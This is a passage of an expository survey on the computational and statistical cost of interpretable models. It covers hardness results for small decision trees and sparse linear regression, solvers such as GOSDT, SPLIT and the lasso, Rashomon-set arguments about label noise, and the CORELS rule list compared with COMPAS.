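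The bound on deciding whether a depth-d tree fits appears to be of this type, because it starts from polynomial reductions to set cover. The bound doesn't specify the power of d, so reducing that power slightly leaves its form unchanged. The Satisfiability Hypothesis also preserves most of the 2023 paper's remark that learning with queries probably has no subexponential algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that vertex cover, the problem behind the 2023 paper's proof, now has a subexponential algorithm. But the proof turns a SAT problem of size n into a learning problem with N variables, where N is roughly n². A randomised version of the hypothesis would therefore still rule out learning in time 2^(N^a) for any a below 1/2.

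The 2022 bounds on constructing a tree are harder to recover under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The usual reduction divides the n variables of a SAT formula into k groups and creates one set for each way of assigning values to a group's variables, so choosing k sets amounts to choosing a full assignment. Writing down the sets takes about 2^(n/k) time. In the tree bounds, k grows so slowly that this is more time than the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out, so the argument gives no contradiction. ETH was enough because it rules out every exponent that grows more slowly than n, and n/k does so as long as k keeps growing.

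### Does the set-cover conjecture survive?

The strongest bound in the 2022 paper, n^Ω(log s), matches the running time of Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm. With n = 100 variables and s = 1,024 leaves, n^(log₂ s) is 10^20, while n^(log₂ log₂ s), the form of the weaker bound, is about 4.4 million.

The stronger bound assumes a conjecture about set cover. A simple greedy algorithm finds a cover at most ln N times larger than necessary, where N is the size of the problem. The conjecture is that, for k up to some power of N, no algorithm running in time N^o(k) can distinguish problems with a cover of k sets from those whose smallest cover is larger by a factor of (1 − b)·ln N, for some constant b below 1. The conjecture isn't about SAT, so the failure of ETH doesn't refute it directly. But that failure removes both of the reasons Koch and colleagues gave for believing it, which were that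 lower bounds based on ETH supported it and that ETH might eventually imply it.

The new SAT algorithms also give no obvious way to refute the conjecture. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, examines a related problem: choosing one point from each row of a k × k grid so that all the chosen points are linked. Direct translations into SAT either use clauses whose length grows with the problem or add too many variables for the new algorithms to be fast enough. Set cover has the same difficulty, because whether an element is covered depends on every set that contains it.

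Molter also describes a proposal by Stefan Szeider to assume outright that this grid problem is hard. That assumption would still imply that no algorithm can find k mutually linked points among n in f(k) · n^o(k) time, for any function f. Finding linked points is a different problem from approximating set cover, so this supports the conjecture only by analogy.

None of this makes trees easier to learn in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the standard method used by practical SAT solvers.

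### How exact solvers find small trees

Software can still find provably optimal trees on many real datasets. Most of the hardness results concern trees that grow with the number of variables. In the 2023 and 2024 papers, a problem with 1,000 variables has a tree with on the order of 1,000 leaves, which nobody would read as a whole. If the depth is fixed, dynamic programming can find an optimal tree in polynomial time, although the exponent grows with the depth. With 100 yes-or-no variables and at most five questions per path, the solver may have to choose the next question for about 64 million combinations of up to four earlier answers.

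Branch and bound skips most of them. One such solver is GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), which Cynthia Rudin, Margo Seltzer and colleagues published in 2020. It minimises the proportion of training errors plus a penalty for each leaf. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the penalty is 0.01, so an extra leaf must correct more than ten errors to be worthwhile. The search works as follows:

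1. Find a reasonable tree quickly, perhaps greedily. With 100 errors and six leaves, its score is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16.
2. For each possible first question, calculate a score that no tree starting with it can beat. Applicants with identical recorded facts but different outcomes make some errors unavoidable. If they force at least 80 errors on one side and 70 on the other, and each side has at least one leaf, the score is at least 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17.
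3. Discard that question and every tree that starts with it, since 0.17 is worse than 0.16.
4. Repeat within the remaining branches, and lower the score to beat whenever a better tree turns up.
5. Store the result for each subset of applicants, because the same questions asked in a different order lead to the same subset.

When the search finishes, no tree within the limits has a better score on the training data than the one it returns. The solver can therefore show that an existing tree is more complex than it needs to be, at least on those data. If the bounds are loose, the solver may run out of time or memory before it finishes, and this risk grows quickly with the number of variables and the allowed depth.

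*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents SPLIT (Sparse Lookahead for Interpretable Trees), an algorithm that saves time by trying every combination of questions only near the top of the tree, down to a chosen depth. It estimates the rest by completing each candidate greedily. After choosing the best top, it replaces the greedy endings with optimal ones.

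For 100 variables, a depth of five and exhaustive search over the first two levels, there are 19,800 combinations of two answers. Completing the tree greedily below each combination takes at most seven questions, so the first stage chooses a question at about 139,000 places. Solving the four lower parts of the chosen tree exactly adds about 77,000. The total of about 216,000 is roughly 300 times smaller than the 64 million places in the full search, before either method discards anything. The paper reports that the method runs orders of magnitude faster than exact solvers, with a negligible loss in performance. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, looks only one question ahead and repeats the process in each branch. Its running time grows roughly as the square of the number of variables.

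SPLIT does not guarantee an optimal tree, and it can lose a lot of accuracy when two questions are informative only in combination. Suppose half of all applicants are self-employed. The other half all repay, and a self-employed applicant repays when exactly one of two further conditions holds. Each condition holds for half of the self-employed applicants, independently of the other. The best tree first splits on self-employment and classifies everyone correctly with three levels of questions.

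If SPLIT searches only the first level exhaustively, it scores each first question by completing the tree greedily. Neither condition is informative alone, so the greedy step picks an irrelevant variable if one has a slight chance correlation. Only one question then remains, which is not enough to find the pattern. SPLIT therefore estimates an error of nearly 25% for a first question that leads to a perfect tree, and may choose another one. The exact search in its last stage cannot undo that choice. Searching the first two levels exhaustively avoids the mistake here but takes longer.

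## What does it cost to use only a few input variables?

Suppose a lender records d = 10,000 variables for each borrower, and the loss on a loan is a weighted sum of k = 10 of them plus random noise. Sparse linear regression is the task of predicting the loss from such data without knowing which ten variables matter. If the learner returns ten variables and their weights, the lender can read the whole model on one line. As with small trees, finding that model can take too long. Faster methods exist, but they may need far more data.

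### Sixty-nine examples or ten thousand

Best subset selection fits an ordinary least-squares model to every set of k variables and keeps the set with the lowest training error. Below, prediction error means the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true weighted sum, leaving out the noise. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*, recall that on the order of k·ln(d/k) examples are both necessary and sufficient for a small fixed prediction error, if computing time doesn't matter. For the lender this is 10·ln(1,000), or about 69, up to a constant factor. The number is small because, as with finite classes of trees, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. There are about 2.7 × 10^33 sets of ten variables, a number whose natural logarithm is about 77.

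The constant depends on the noise and the target. Reducing the error to a tenth of the noise variance takes about ten times as many examples as reducing it to the noise variance itself.

A computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 10^17 years to try them all. Ordinary least squares on all 10,000 variables is fast, but its average error on the training inputs is the noise variance times d/m, where d is the number of variables and m is the number of examples, so it needs 100,000 examples to reach a tenth of the noise variance. Without further assumptions about the data, every known polynomial-time algorithm needs on the order of d examples.

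### The lasso

The most popular fast method is the lasso. It chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/2m)·(sum of squared training errors) + λ·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the lasso moves each least-squares weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.2, weights of 1.5, −0.6 and 0.1 become 1.3, −0.4 and 0. To get exactly k variables, the learner can keep the k largest weights and drop the rest.

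The lasso nearly closes the gap when no sparse combination of variables almost cancels out. The precise requirement, called the restricted eigenvalue condition, applies to any weights concentrated on k variables, meaning that the absolute weights on all other variables add up to at most three times those on the k. For such weights, the root mean square of the weighted sum must be at least γ times the square root of the sum of squared weights. The lasso then needs on the order of k·ln(d)/γ² examples. For uncorrelated variables, γ is close to 1. If two variables have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a variance of 0.02 instead of 2, so γ is at most 0.1 and the guarantee requires at least 100 times as many examples.

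Such correlations need not make prediction harder in principle. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, point out that duplicating a variable violates the condition but does not affect how well a sparse model can predict. Correlations can still greatly increase the lasso's error. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015), in *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?*, prove that on some data this error falls only as 1/√m, while that of best subset selection falls as 1/m.

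The lasso can fail when the input variables are daily bank balances and the balance changes by an independent random amount each day. *On the Power of Preconditioning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) simulates 32,768 such balances and sets the label to three times the last day's change. Only the last two balances matter, with weights of 3 and −3. Once every variable is scaled to variance 1, those weights become about 543 and −543. The penalty on such large weights leads the lasso to choose many small weights on other days that happen to fit the examples. For some labels that depend on two balances, the lasso needs at least on the order of √d examples, whereas k·ln(d/k) is much smaller. With d = 32,768 variables and k = 2 that matter, these are about 181 and 19.

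The lasso's failure here doesn't show that the problem is hard. Kelner and colleagues fix the method by changing the variables before running it. They replace the balances with the daily changes, which are independent. Each balance is the sum of all earlier changes, so a model that used only a few balances may need thousands of weights on the changes. To avoid this, they group the changes into blocks of different lengths, and with these blocks as variables a few weights are enough again. The new method needs at most on the order of k·(log d)³ examples. For a problem of this size, that bound is above 181 examples, but in the simulation the method recovered the weights from far fewer examples than the ordinary lasso.

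A lasso model that predicts well may still include the wrong variables, which matters to someone reading it. Suppose the label is x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent with variance 1. A third variable, also with variance 1, is 0.6·x1 + 0.6·x2 plus independent noise. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, the lasso returns weights of about 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, so it includes a variable that adds nothing. *Preconditioning to comply with the Irrepresentable Condition* (2012) discusses the condition that this example violates. Roughly, the relevant variables must not predict an irrelevant one too strongly. Here the two coefficients of 0.6 add up to 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

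### When the answer must be sparse

The 2014 theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies to every polynomial-time learner that must return at most k non-zero weights. It assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in NP, even with a reasonably short advice string that depends only on the size of the input. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not affect it.

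The proof starts from exact cover by triples, the task of choosing triples from an allowed list so that each element appears in exactly one of them. It turns each possible triple into an input variable and each element into an example with label 1. A triple's variable is 1 for its three elements and 0 for all others. Additional examples and variables rule out triples that are not on the list. With six elements, a model with only two non-zero weights on triples can fit all six labels only if the two triples don't overlap, so finding the model means finding a cover. Without the limit on the number of weights, and with every triple allowed, a weight of 0.1 on each of the 20 triples also fits, because each element belongs to ten of them and its prediction is therefore 1. This solution requires no search, so the proof doesn't apply to learners that may use every variable.

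Zhang and colleagues combine many copies of this construction with faint random numbers, which fix γ at any chosen value below about 0.03. On the resulting data, with noise variance σ², best subset selection has an error of at most order

σ²·k·ln(d)/m.

For some true weights, every fast learner with a sparse answer has an expected error of at least order

σ²·k^(1−δ)·ln(d)/(γ²·m),

where δ can be as small as desired. At γ = 0.01 the two differ by a factor of about 10,000, apart from constants and k^δ. The dependence on γ is the same as in the lasso's guarantee, so no other fast method with a sparse answer can avoid it on all data.

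The theorem applies only when k grows with d. If k stays at ten, best subset selection takes polynomial time, although the lender would still have to wait 10^17 years. The theorem also uses specially designed data, but *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proves hardness for data in which almost all examples are random draws from a correlated normal distribution. The proof assumes that a lattice problem is hard: given a set of vectors and a point close to a sum of them with plus or minus signs, find the signs. New cryptographic standards rely on the hardness of closely related problems.

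*Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) shows that the problem remains hard even if the learner may use many times more than k variables, so a reader who accepts a somewhat longer list still cannot count on a faster search. The result assumes that some problems in NP have no randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithm, and the new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute this assumption.

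A fast algorithm can match the training error of the best k-variable model, to any chosen accuracy, by using on the order of k·κ variables. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest mean square that a weighted sum of a limited number of variables can have when the squared weights add up to 1. Two variables with a correlation of 0.99 already give κ = 199. With k = 10, the model would then use about 2,000 variables, up to a constant factor, which is too many for anyone to read at a glance.

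*The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) proves that, if the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis holds, no fast algorithm can replace κ with any smaller power of κ in this bound. The hypothesis is that no fast algorithm can reliably tell apart two kinds of network: those where some small set of points has few links to the rest, and those where every set of that size has almost all its links leading outside it. A Gemini-based system at Google first found the proof.

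### When the answer may use every variable

Three-term formulas became fast to learn once the learner no longer had to return a formula of that form, but removing the sparsity requirement may help less. Buhai and colleagues give evidence that fast learners need roughly k² examples, or d if that is smaller, even when they are allowed to give every variable a non-zero weight.

They start from a detection problem with d + 1 variables and no labels. Either all the variables are independent with variance 1, or a hidden group of k + 1 is tied together, so that adding and subtracting its members in the right pattern gives a sum that barely varies. Telling the two cases apart is a form of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which looks for a few variables whose weighted sum has an unusual variance. A regression learner can do it as follows:

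1. Use the first variable as the label and the others as inputs. If there is a hidden group, the first variable is known to belong to it.
2. Run the learner and compute its predictions for the same examples.
3. Report a hidden group if the predictions are large, and independence if they are close to zero.

If the variables are independent, the label is pure noise and the true weights are all zero, so predictions with an error of 0.01 have a root mean square of at most 0.1. In the simplest version of the other case, the hidden sum is exactly zero, so the label equals a sum of the other k members with plus and minus signs. Accurate predictions must then be about as large as the label, with a root mean square of at least 0.5. The test uses only the predictions, so it works however many variables the learner uses.

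In this simple version, the label contains noise in one case and none in the other, so the proof could not use a learner that is given the noise level. The full proof therefore lets the hidden sum vary slightly, pairs data of both kinds, and adds their first variables to form the label. This makes the noise level the same whichever half contains the group, and the learner's predictions then show which half that is.

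A fast regression learner that needed far fewer than k² and d examples would therefore solve sparse PCA in a range where theorists believe no fast algorithm can. Buhai and colleagues state this belief as an explicit assumption. For d = 10,000, the sample sizes are as follows, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Relevant variables k | Enough without a time limit, k·ln(d/k) | Evidence that fast learners need, min(k², d) | Enough for least squares, d |
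|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 174 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 461 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At k = 10, the first two numbers are too close to establish a gap because the constants are unknown. At k = 100, the evidence suggests that a lender who gave up readability would still need about as much data as least squares does.

*Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) independently finds the same k² barrier as Buhai and colleagues, but for error on new examples rather than on the training examples. It also presents a fast algorithm that rescales the variables before running the lasso. The algorithm needs on the order of k²·ln d examples when a few unobserved factors cause the correlations.

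The evidence for the sparse PCA assumption is weaker than it was in 2024. Buhai and colleagues supported the assumption by proving that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data fail with fewer than about k² examples. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes the low-degree conjecture as the belief that, for a certain class of problems, all polynomial-time algorithms fail whenever such polynomials do. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a version that also covers slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard polynomial-time version. Mao's counterexample hides an algebraic pattern that no low-degree polynomial detects but that a simple matrix calculation finds, even after some noise is added. These refutations make the failure of low-degree polynomials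 weaker evidence for the k² barrier, but neither provides a faster algorithm for sparse PCA, so the barrier could still be real.

It is also unclear how much of the cost comes from readability. For sparse answers, the proven gap grows without limit as γ shrinks, while for dense answers the evidence goes only as far as k². The hard cases of Buhai and colleagues can't extend that evidence, because the lasso solves them with on the order of k²·ln d examples. But no known fast algorithm works on all data with far fewer than d examples, even when dense answers are allowed. The difference may therefore reflect the limits of current proofs rather than the cost of sparsity.

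### When the relevant variables are random

All these hardness results allow the relevant variables to be chosen to suit the correlations in the data. Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, leave the correlations arbitrary and assume instead that the k relevant variables are a uniformly random set. A fast algorithm then reaches prediction error ε, for all but a fraction δ of such sets, with a number of examples of order

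k⁴·(ln ln κ)²·ln(d)/(ε²·δ),

where κ is again a measure of how nearly sparse combinations can cancel.

The algorithm uses the fact that the lasso works well if the true weights are small. Large weights can be necessary only if the relevant variables almost cancel out. If random sets of k variables often almost cancel out, some k − 1 variables must nearly reproduce a sizeable share of all the others. The algorithm finds such variables and adds them to a list of references. It then replaces each variable they nearly reproduce with the small part they miss, scaled up. For example, if thousands of prices follow inflation, it can keep a few as references and record how far each of the others departs from them.

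Each round replaces the bound on the largest weight that may be needed with roughly its square root, so a bound of 10^16 falls to about 10 in four rounds. After the last round, the algorithm fits a least-squares model, limiting the total absolute weight on all variables except the reference variables.

The guarantee doesn't help the lender with 10,000 variables. For k = 10, k⁴·ln d is already about 92,000, before dividing by ε² and δ. The guarantee is useful only when d is very large compared with k.

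The result is compatible with the k² barrier, because in the hard cases of Buhai and colleagues the variables that matter nearly cancel out. Ten variables drawn at random from 10,000 would almost never form such a group. Whether real data are closer to the random case depends on the task. A lender predicting from the latest change in a balance needs two strongly correlated variables with opposite weights, which a random choice would rarely pick.

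Chandrasekaran and colleagues also guarantee only that the predictions are accurate. Their algorithm may give every variable a non-zero weight, so the lender could predict losses from relatively little data but still have a model that no one can read.

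## Why do simple models sometimes match complex ones?

Most hardness results allow for worst-case data. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and colleagues argue that real data are often much easier to model, and that on many problems requiring an interpretable model reduces accuracy very little, if at all. They reason that a huge number of models fit such data about equally well, so at least one of those models is probably simple.

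### Many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a Kurosawa film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with credit records from the scoring company FICO. Seven kinds of model, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, predicted loan defaults with average test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. A decision tree with seven leaves, which the solver GOSDT found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%.

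Models that perform similarly well can rely on different variables. Scrambling one variable, an external risk estimate, raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% but raised the loss of a readable two-layer additive model by only 1%. Reading one good model therefore shows how that model decides, but not which variables matter to good models in general.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class as all models f with

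T(f) ≤ T(fitted) + θ,

where T is again the training error, "fitted" is the model that minimises it, and θ is a margin that the user chooses. If the lowest training error is 27% and θ is 3 percentage points, the set contains every model with a training error of up to 30%. The Rashomon ratio is the proportion of the whole class that belongs to the set. It is 1% if 1,000 models out of 100,000 qualify. For infinite classes, volumes replace the counts.

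### The packing argument

A large set of good complex models, called a Rashomon set, may not include a readable one. Semenova and colleagues therefore also assume that every model in the set has a simpler model close to it, a condition from approximation theory.

Suppose that every complex model with a training error of up to 29% has a readable neighbour, meaning a readable model that disagrees with it on at most 1% of the training examples. The errors of the two models differ by at most one percentage point, so the neighbour has an error of up to 30%, which puts it in the Rashomon set under the margin above. Two complex models that disagree on more than 2% of the examples can't share a neighbour, because it would have to disagree with each of them on at most 1%. If there are 50 complex models with errors of up to 29%, and every two of them disagree on more than 2% of the examples, the set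 contains at least 50 different readable models.

The general theorem replaces the 1% with a distance δ. It counts how many balls of radius δ fit into the Rashomon set without overlapping, which is called a packing number, and guarantees at least that many simple models. It has these conditions:

- The loss is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most a constant K times the distance between two models.
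- Every model in the Rashomon set has a model from the simpler class within distance δ.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of radius δ.

The theorem also bounds the gap between these simple models' training error and true error, using only the complexity of the simpler class.

### How much the closeness condition assumes

In the example, the best complex model has an error of 27%, so the closeness condition guarantees a readable model with an error of at most 28%. This holds even if the Rashomon set is small. A larger set only raises the guaranteed number of readable models, which may make one easier to find.

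The size of the set of good models matters more if we assume less about closeness. Semenova and colleagues consider a simple class drawn at random from a complex class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a simple class of 526 models has a more than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models for the same chance. They call this example artificial, since nobody chooses a readable class at random. Small trees could all lie in a part of the complex class that contains no good models.

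Whether the closeness condition holds depends on the classes. Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones and trees can approximate any function. However, the tree needed to approximate a function can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the lender's staircase. Semenova and colleagues list an approximation result with similar growth and acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets people use in practice.

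They offer indirect evidence instead. On all 52 datasets they tried, they compared increasingly complex model classes, such as trees of growing depth. At first, the lowest training error fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. Beyond a certain complexity, the error levelled off and the ratio fell. They suggest choosing the class at this turning point.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr also propose a quick test in the peer-reviewed version of their work, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). An analyst first runs several different standard methods. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a slow search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

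### From noise to simpler models

This leaves the question of why so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute it to randomness in the labels. Whether someone released from prison will commit another crime within two years depends partly on events that no dataset records, such as finding a job. They describe a path with four steps:

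1. Noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model has an error e and each label flips with probability ρ. The model now counts as wrong if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label did not flip. Its measured error is (1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ), which equals ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. With e = 10% and ρ = 30%, this is 34%, and the variance of the loss rises from 0.09 to about 0.22.
2. A more variable loss makes the training error a less reliable guide. The main term in their bound on the gap between true and training error grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it rises by 58%.
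3. The analyst notices the overfitting in cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from training, and moves to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger proportion of the models are nearly as good as the best one. This makes it more plausible that an even simpler model is among them.

The evidence differs by step. Semenova and colleagues prove the first step for several kinds of label noise. For the third step, they added label noise to four real datasets and found that cross-validation selected shallower CART trees as the noise increased. For the fourth, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that the ratio fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more variables. They also prove that the ratio falls with depth for complete trees, assuming that every leaf of a good tree has a clear majority of correct predictions and that enough of the variables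 are uninformative.

A high Rashomon ratio is weak evidence of a good simple model, because the Rashomon set includes any model that performs nearly as well as the best in its own class, even if that best model is poor. For example, when all inputs are equally likely, every shallow tree does exactly as well as a coin toss on the parity function, so the class of shallow trees has a Rashomon ratio of 100% by true error. The third step guards against mistaking a high ratio for good performance by using cross-validation to compare the simpler class with the more complex one.

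Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set even when the model class stays the same. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed all good trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. In most datasets the trees' predictions also differed more, though the theorem about these differences shows only that their upper bound rises. The researchers say that most of the support for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes from experiments rather than tight bounds.

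### What noise does to a gap

In the formula from the first step, the term ρ is the same for any two models, so label noise multiplies the gap between their true errors by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a neural network has a true error of 10% and a readable model has one of 15%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the measured errors are 34% and 36%, so the five-point gap shrinks to two. With a margin of three points, the readable model is outside the Rashomon set on clean labels but inside it on noisy ones.

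This amount of noise is realistic, since Semenova and colleagues cite estimates of 8% to 38.5% for real datasets. But the gap never reaches zero while ρ is below 50%, so the network remains more accurate. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a learning method noise tolerant if training on noisy labels gives the same accuracy on clean data as training on clean labels. Minimising the proportion of errors has this property when the noise is uniform. However, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves this only for the true error, which nobody can observe. If some inputs have noisier labels than others, the guarantee also requires the class to contain a perfect model.

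Label noise makes it harder to identify the better model from a finite sample. Suppose a neural network and a simple model disagree on 5% of cases, and the network is right on all of them. With clean labels, 59 test cases give a 95% chance that the network scores higher. With 30% of the labels flipped, it takes about 370. At that noise level, a hospital with 100 cases could not reliably tell which model is better, while a bank with 100,000 could.

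How much the hidden gap matters depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks recorded some repayments wrongly, the readable model still makes five more mistakes per hundred borrowers about who actually repaid. If the flips represent chance events after the loan, such as a borrower losing a job, future borrowers face the same chances, and the readable model is only two points worse. Semenova and colleagues expect real data to contain both kinds of noise.

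The noise argument therefore depends on the amount of data. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the work on Rashomon sets as the case in which a readable class adds little approximation error compared with how much it reduces estimation error. With enough data, that reduction disappears and only the approximation error remains. More noise increases the amount of data required to reach this point, because the analyst needs more data to learn the same pattern.

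### Tasks with little noise

Rudin (2025) accepts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the argument does not cover every task. Rudin distinguishes noisy problems, where the same input can have different labels, from non-noisy ones, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the label is always the same. Rudin places computer vision and language processing in the non-noisy group and says that very complex neural networks dominate both.

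Language fits this division less neatly. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem by this definition, because several words can usually continue a sentence, but large neural networks do it far better than any model a person could read. With enough text, they can learn complicated patterns despite the noise.

When a complicated function determines the labels exactly, the Rashomon set can be tiny. Rudin and colleagues use this to explain why imitating a finished model usually does involve a trade-off. A small tree trained to copy a neural network learns from the network's labels, which contain no randomness, so every difference between the two models counts as an error. A tree of the same size trained on real loan outcomes might predict them as well as the network does.

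But low noise doesn't always mean a small Rashomon set. Almost any method does well on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which Rudin and colleagues attribute to the large distances between the classes. In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) lists other causes besides noise and small samples, including unobserved variables and training objectives with many separate minima. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that large neural networks also have many equally good versions with different internal mechanisms. Having more of these networks does not help if no readable model is close to any of them.

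### Rudin's case against black boxes

Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complex models, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He also described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are about equally accurate. Rudin replies that the dilemma cannot generally coexist with a large Rashomon effect. Her reply requires that there be enough noise in the data and that the class of simple models approximate the complex class well.

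Rudin also thinks Breiman had weaker simple models in mind, linear models and the trees CART finds. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending must rise or fall with age at a constant rate. A generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per variable, can let the risk fall and then level off. CART's greedy search often misses the best small trees, so Breiman may have mistaken the search's errors for a limitation of trees in general. Part of the disagreement is about which models count as readable. A user who can follow only a linear model may still face the trade-off Breiman saw.

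Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac (now FICO), objected to Breiman's claim at the time. In Hoadley's tests, models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well, and a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data.

Rudin's own example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a type of linear model. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), an August interview, Rudin says the black boxes recommended repairs that made no sense. Power engineers could read the simple models and helped correct both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes. INFORMS (2026), reporting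 on a keynote by Rudin, calls this the project's turning point. The packing theorem doesn't explain the improvement, because it takes the data as fixed. A black box retrained on the corrected data might also have improved, but the engineers could not have used it to find the errors.

The example fits Fazelpour's argument that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a conflict between the values behind them. On this account, a trade-off exists only when the Rashomon set contains no readable model, so a lender who tolerates a three-point loss in accuracy may face no trade-off, while one who tolerates only a one-point loss does. Even when there is a trade-off, the less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions if its users can catch its mistakes.

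Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, such as those based on predictions of reoffending, when outcomes are noisy and interpretable models have performed well on similar problems. They object that a company can keep a black box secret and offer explanations that name the wrong factors or omit most of the reasoning. They allow exceptions when a model is always right, when nobody needs a reason, or when building an interpretable model is impractical. In the interview, Rudin also accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs in medical images. Rudin says of large language models that "we don't know what interpretability means for them".

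## How large is the accuracy gap on real tabular data?

Tabular data come in rows and columns, such as one row per borrower and one column per recorded fact. On such data, the measured gap in predictive performance between readable and opaque models ranges from zero to about 19 percentage points. The gap depends on the dataset and on how good the researchers' readable and opaque models were.

### Three rules and 130 questions

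The best-known measurement found no gap. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend from 1 to 10, and calculating it takes more than 130 pieces of information. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a short rule list that could do the same job. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), found this one:

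1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The data cover people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The news organisation ProPublica collected the data to investigate the score. Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46% faced a new charge within two years.

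CORELS works like the tree solver GOSDT but penalizes each rule instead of each leaf. The penalty here was half a percentage point of training error. The algorithm chose from about 122 possible conditions, which can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three.

In ten rounds of testing on held-back data, the rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy. COMPAS had 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would score 54%. Angelino and colleagues also ran eight other learning algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. We would expect this if noise explains small gaps.

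The test could have missed a small gap. With 6,907 people, chance alone typically moves an accuracy near 66% by about 0.6 points. The complex methods also ran with default settings. Their inputs were 13 yes-or-no facts, such as "aged 21 to 22", so they could not use exact ages or numbers of offences.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a "myth", and uses the rule list as its main example. The example suits the argument well because the decisions affect people's liberty, the rule list fits on four lines, and ProPublica had accused COMPAS of racial bias when nobody outside the company could check the formula. A long questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one error.

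However, COMPAS is a poor example of a complex model. Rudin points out that experts designed it without any standard learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. Matching its accuracy therefore shows that secrecy did not make its predictions more accurate on these data. The evidence on whether complexity improves accuracy comes from the random forests and the other learning algorithms.

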